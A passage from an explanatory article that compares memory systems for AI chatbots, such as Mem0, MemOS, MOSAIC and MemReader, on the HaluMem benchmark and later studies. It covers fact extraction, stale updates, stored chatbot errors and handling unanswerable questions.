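| Zep | – | 47.3 | 0.42 | 52.3 | 55.5 | – |

Four of the five systems with an extraction score found fewer than 60% of the expected facts. Five of the six missed more than half of the updates, and none answered 70% of the questions correctly. But the extraction scores are strict. Mem0's rises from 42.9% to 65.0% when partial matches earn half credit and important facts count for more, which means many of its losses were details or minor facts.

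Chen and colleagues attribute the missed updates mainly to extraction, since a system can't revise a fact it never stored. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Supermemory extracted almost as many facts as Mem0 and made far fewer correct updates. On HaluMem-Long, Supermemory's extraction score rose to 53.0%, but its rate of correct updates barely improved, to 17.0%.

The unrelated material in HaluMem-Long reduced Mem0's extraction to only 3.2% of the expected facts. Someone who uses the same assistant for homework and for talking about family might see a similar problem, though probably a milder one.

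Even then, Mem0 answered 28.1% of the questions correctly. Most of that score may have required no memory, because about 24% of the questions ask about something the user never mentioned. The right answer to these is that the assistant doesn't know, so a system with an empty memory could get them all right.

### Why a low rate of wrong updates can mislead

All six systems have wrong-update rates of about 1% or less, but these low rates alone don't show that the systems update well. The rate is a share of all the updates a system should have made, including those it missed, so a system that changes nothing gets a perfect score.

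Memobase and MemOS got similar shares of the 3,122 updates wrong, 0.55% (about 17) and 0.42% (about 13). But Memobase made about 162 correct updates, while MemOS made about 1,939. Of the updates that each system got either right or wrong, Memobase got 9.6% wrong and MemOS 0.7%.

The lowest rate of wrong updates in the results is 0.03%, for Mem0 on HaluMem-Long. Mem0 made only one wrong update there, but it also missed 98.5% of the updates it should have made. Chen and colleagues warn against reading these low rates as a strength.

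A missed update and a wrong one could be equally harmful to Mira, because the chatbot recommends the wrong city whether Leeds is still in its memory or has been replaced with Hull.

### What the assistant said and the user never confirmed

An extractor that reads both sides of a conversation can store the chatbot's mistakes as facts about the user. Suppose Mira has never said where she grew up, but the chatbot tells her, "York should feel familiar, since you grew up there." She doesn't correct it and carries on talking about Lisbon. If the system stores "Mira grew up in York", the entry will look like something she said, and later replies will repeat the error. The ChatGPT entry about a fashion director probably arose in a similar way.

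HaluMem includes 2,648 such statements. Each is false but resembles something true about the user, and the simulated user does not correct it. MemOS kept out 44.9% of them and stored the other 1,460 or so, about 73 per user. Real chatbots may misremember less often than this script requires, so the count does not indicate how many MemOS would store for a real user.

Systems that extracted more generally kept out fewer of these statements. Memobase extracted the fewest expected facts and kept out the most of these statements, but a system that stored nothing would keep out all of them. MemOS created 71,793 entries on HaluMem-Medium, more than four times as many as Mem0. The main extraction score doesn't penalise extra entries, so a developer who tuned a system only for that score would have a reason to store more.

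Extracting facts only from the user's messages would avoid this error but lose information. If the chatbot asks, "Is Ana still nursing?" and Mira replies, "Yes, and she loves it," Ana's profession appears only in the chatbot's question. A better rule would store a detail from the chatbot's messages only when the user confirms it, and would record both messages as the source. Silence or a reply about something else wouldn't count as confirmation.

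### The company behind MemOS, and later results

MemOS did best on extraction, updates and question answering. Six of *HaluMem*'s nine authors work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS. This connection doesn't discredit the results, because the data and code are public and the paper reports MemOS's weakness with unconfirmed statements. But MemOS's lead needs independent replication, which the later papers don't provide.

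| System, on HaluMem-Medium | Expected facts extracted | Updates correct | Questions correct | Unconfirmed statements kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS (original test) | 74.1% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 44.9% |
| MOSAIC | 83.9% | 55.8% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| MemReader-4B | 96.6% | 94.6% | 57.0% | 19.2% |

*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, which compares each new fact with similar entries before saving it. If they conflict, MOSAIC updates the old entry, rejects the new one or marks both for review. It scored above 70% on the questions. It also extracted more than MemOS while keeping out more unconfirmed statements, so extracting more doesn't have to mean letting in more of them. But the team copied the other systems' scores from the original paper and ran MOSAIC with a newer model, Qwen3.5-plus, which may account for some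 of the gain.

On HaluMem-Long, MOSAIC answered 70.75% of the questions correctly and reportedly extracted 90.7% of the facts. The extraction figure is hard to accept because only 4,163 of MOSAIC's entries matched the expected facts, so each would have had to cover two or three facts to reach that rate. The published HaluMem-Long results also combine two separate runs.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemReader*, trained a small model, MemReader-4B, to choose whether to store a detail, wait for more information, search the memory first or ignore the detail. The model extracted and updated memories almost perfectly, yet it answered fewer questions correctly than MemOS. It also stored about 81% of the unconfirmed statements. The paper's table marks a lower score on this measure as better, but HaluMem defines it so that higher is better.

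False entries could explain the poor answers, but a smaller version of MemReader kept out more of them (33.8%) and gave wrong answers just as often. The poor answers could also arise because GPT-4.1-mini wrote and marked MemReader's answers, while the other scores in the table match the original scores, which used GPT-4o. Kang and colleagues, most of whom also work for MemTensor, conclude that better extraction benefits every later stage, but their own answering score is evidence against that.

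Progress has also been uneven. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) describes a system that checks each change to the memory before accepting it. The system extracted 56.7% of the facts, made 46.8% of the updates correctly and missed 48.6%. All three figures are worse than the original scores for MemOS.

A model can answer wrongly even when it is given the right facts. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B the true facts for eight users of HaluMem-Long and asked it 1,438 questions. It answered 64.0% correctly overall, with 74.3% on simple facts but only 34.4% on questions that applied a known preference to a new situation. When the model used a search modelled on MemOS's instead of being given the facts, it scored 47.8%.

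Some of the remaining errors may come from narrow reference answers. One question asks what new physical activity Martin might like to try, and the expected answer is "Other extreme sports". A model that suggested rock climbing might get no credit. The team's own system reached 66.1% by doing much better on questions about things the user had never mentioned, so 64.0% isn't an upper limit.

### Not found, or not used?

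One way to separate the later stages is to give the model the missing material and see whether its answer improves. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) did this for 722 cases in which an assistant using Mem0 could state a user's preference when asked but didn't act on it in a task. If supplying the relevant dialogue fixed the response, the error came from the search. In the remaining failures, the model either couldn't work out the preference from the dialogue or had the preference and still didn't apply it.

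In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that systems fail far more often at using evidence than at keeping it retrievable. They took 835 facts and false or missing details from HaluMem-Medium and asked about each one repeatedly as the conversation history grew. When systems answered wrongly, the evidence was retrievable about ten times as often as it was missing.

This ratio depends on a separate search that the researchers ran over the original sessions to decide whether evidence was retrievable. Mem0, however, answers from its own extracted entries. If it never stored Ana's move but the separate search could find Mira's message of 20 March, the error would count as unused evidence. For systems that extract facts, the ratio therefore combines all four faults in the table about Ana, and it doesn't show that models ignore evidence they were given. It does show that the original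 conversation usually contained an answer that a search could find, which is another reason to keep the transcript.

*MemTrace* also shows that accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the question. Early in the histories, the retrieval system HippoRAG-v2 answered 69.7% of questions about a fact's current state but 33.0% of questions about how it had changed. A system could therefore correctly answer that Ana lives in York but fail to say that she moved there from Leeds.

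Two studies that traced errors within their own systems found that the weakest stage depends on the test. The system in *LazyMem* (2026) retrieves many passages and then has a small model condense them. Three people assigned each of its errors to the first stage that failed, after removing questions with faulty reference answers. On LoCoMo, the 4-billion-parameter version made 60 errors: 24 from retrieval, 12 from condensing and 24 from answering. On LongMemEval, it made 15 errors, with 13 from condensing and none from retrieval.

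*Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) reports a similar difference between benchmarks. Failed retrieval caused 27.2% of 655 errors on LoCoMo but only one of 31 (3.2%) on LongMemEval-S. A developer who tested only on LongMemEval-S could easily conclude that retrieval needed no further work.

### Simple word matching once the facts are current

Deng and Sinchaisri's search method combines word matching with other signals, such as how recent a fact is, how often the system has used it and which people it connects. A standard word-matching search produced an equivalent share of clean memory blocks when it was given the same current facts and the names of the people in the conversation. Deng and Sinchaisri had decided in advance to count a difference of up to two percentage points as equivalent, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.8 to 1.9 points.

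The names mattered much more than the extra signals. Removing the names from word matching lowered its share of clean blocks by about ten points, to 77.4%. Removing the connections between people or the record of past use from the fuller method changed none of the 1,200 outcomes. A search that compared meanings instead of words did slightly worse than word matching with the names, at 83.6%, because it returned more facts about namesakes.

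Word matching probably had an advantage here, because the requests and the stored facts came from similar templates. A request that begins "the standup with Alex is at" shares several words with the fact that completes it. When Mira asks for ideas for a weekend at her sister's, her request shares no words with "Ana lives in York". To find that fact, a companion chatbot would need to include "Mira's sister" in the stored entry or search by meaning as well as by words.

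### Declining when the memory has no answer

A search usually returns something, even when the memory doesn't contain the answer. Deng and Sinchaisri's check for the requested detail caught all 60 of their unanswerable requests about meeting rooms, and it wrongly emptied the block for only 0.2% of the answerable requests in the main test. But the check depends on a fixed list of properties, which ordinary conversation doesn't supply.

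They also tried a rule that needed no list and returned an empty block unless the best result stood out from the rest. It caught none of the 60 unanswerable requests and emptied the block for 15.8% of the answerable ones. On LoCoMo, its most lenient setting caught 95.0% of unanswerable questions but rejected 73.9% of answerable ones. A 7-billion-parameter model acting as judge caught two-thirds of the 60 unanswerable requests, but it rejected so many good blocks that the share of clean ones fell from 89.4% to 56.9%.

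Of the methods Deng and Sinchaisri tested, only the one with a property list was reliable. Fang and colleagues had more success without a list by checking the answer instead of the search results. In their system, a model trained on the user's facts answers first. A second step compares that answer with the stored text, and if the text doesn't support it, an ordinary model answers again from retrieved entries. On HaluMem's questions about unmentioned details, this raised the score from 81.7% to 99.4%. On LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, it reached 73.1%, while the methods without the check scored at most 10.6%.

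However, the check lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 66.1% on questions that contained a false assumption about the user. A companion chatbot needs to recognise both missing information and false assumptions. If Mira asks when Ana's birthday is, the chatbot should say that Mira hasn't told it. If she asks for a present for her sister's new puppy, it should point out that the puppy belongs to her neighbour.

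### From the memory block to the reply

Deng and Sinchaisri gave 240 of their blocks to two small models and asked each model to complete the user's message. Using slot keys to replace outdated facts raised the share of replies that contained the current value and no conflicting one from 70.4% to 92.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 59.2% to 91.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The gain would probably be smaller in leading assistants, whose models are far stronger and better at choosing between dated facts.

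Without keys, 154 of the 240 memory blocks contained a stale value, but the larger model repeated one in only 45 replies and the smaller model in 67. A test that scored only the replies would have missed most of these errors.

How often a stale value reached the reply depended on whether the block also contained the current value. When the researchers added errors to 5% of the keys in each direction, 18.3% of blocks contained a stale value, usually beside the current one, and the larger model repeated it in 4.2% of replies. When some messages arrived out of order, 13.3% of blocks contained a stale value, often without the current one, and the model repeated a stale value in 13.3% of replies.
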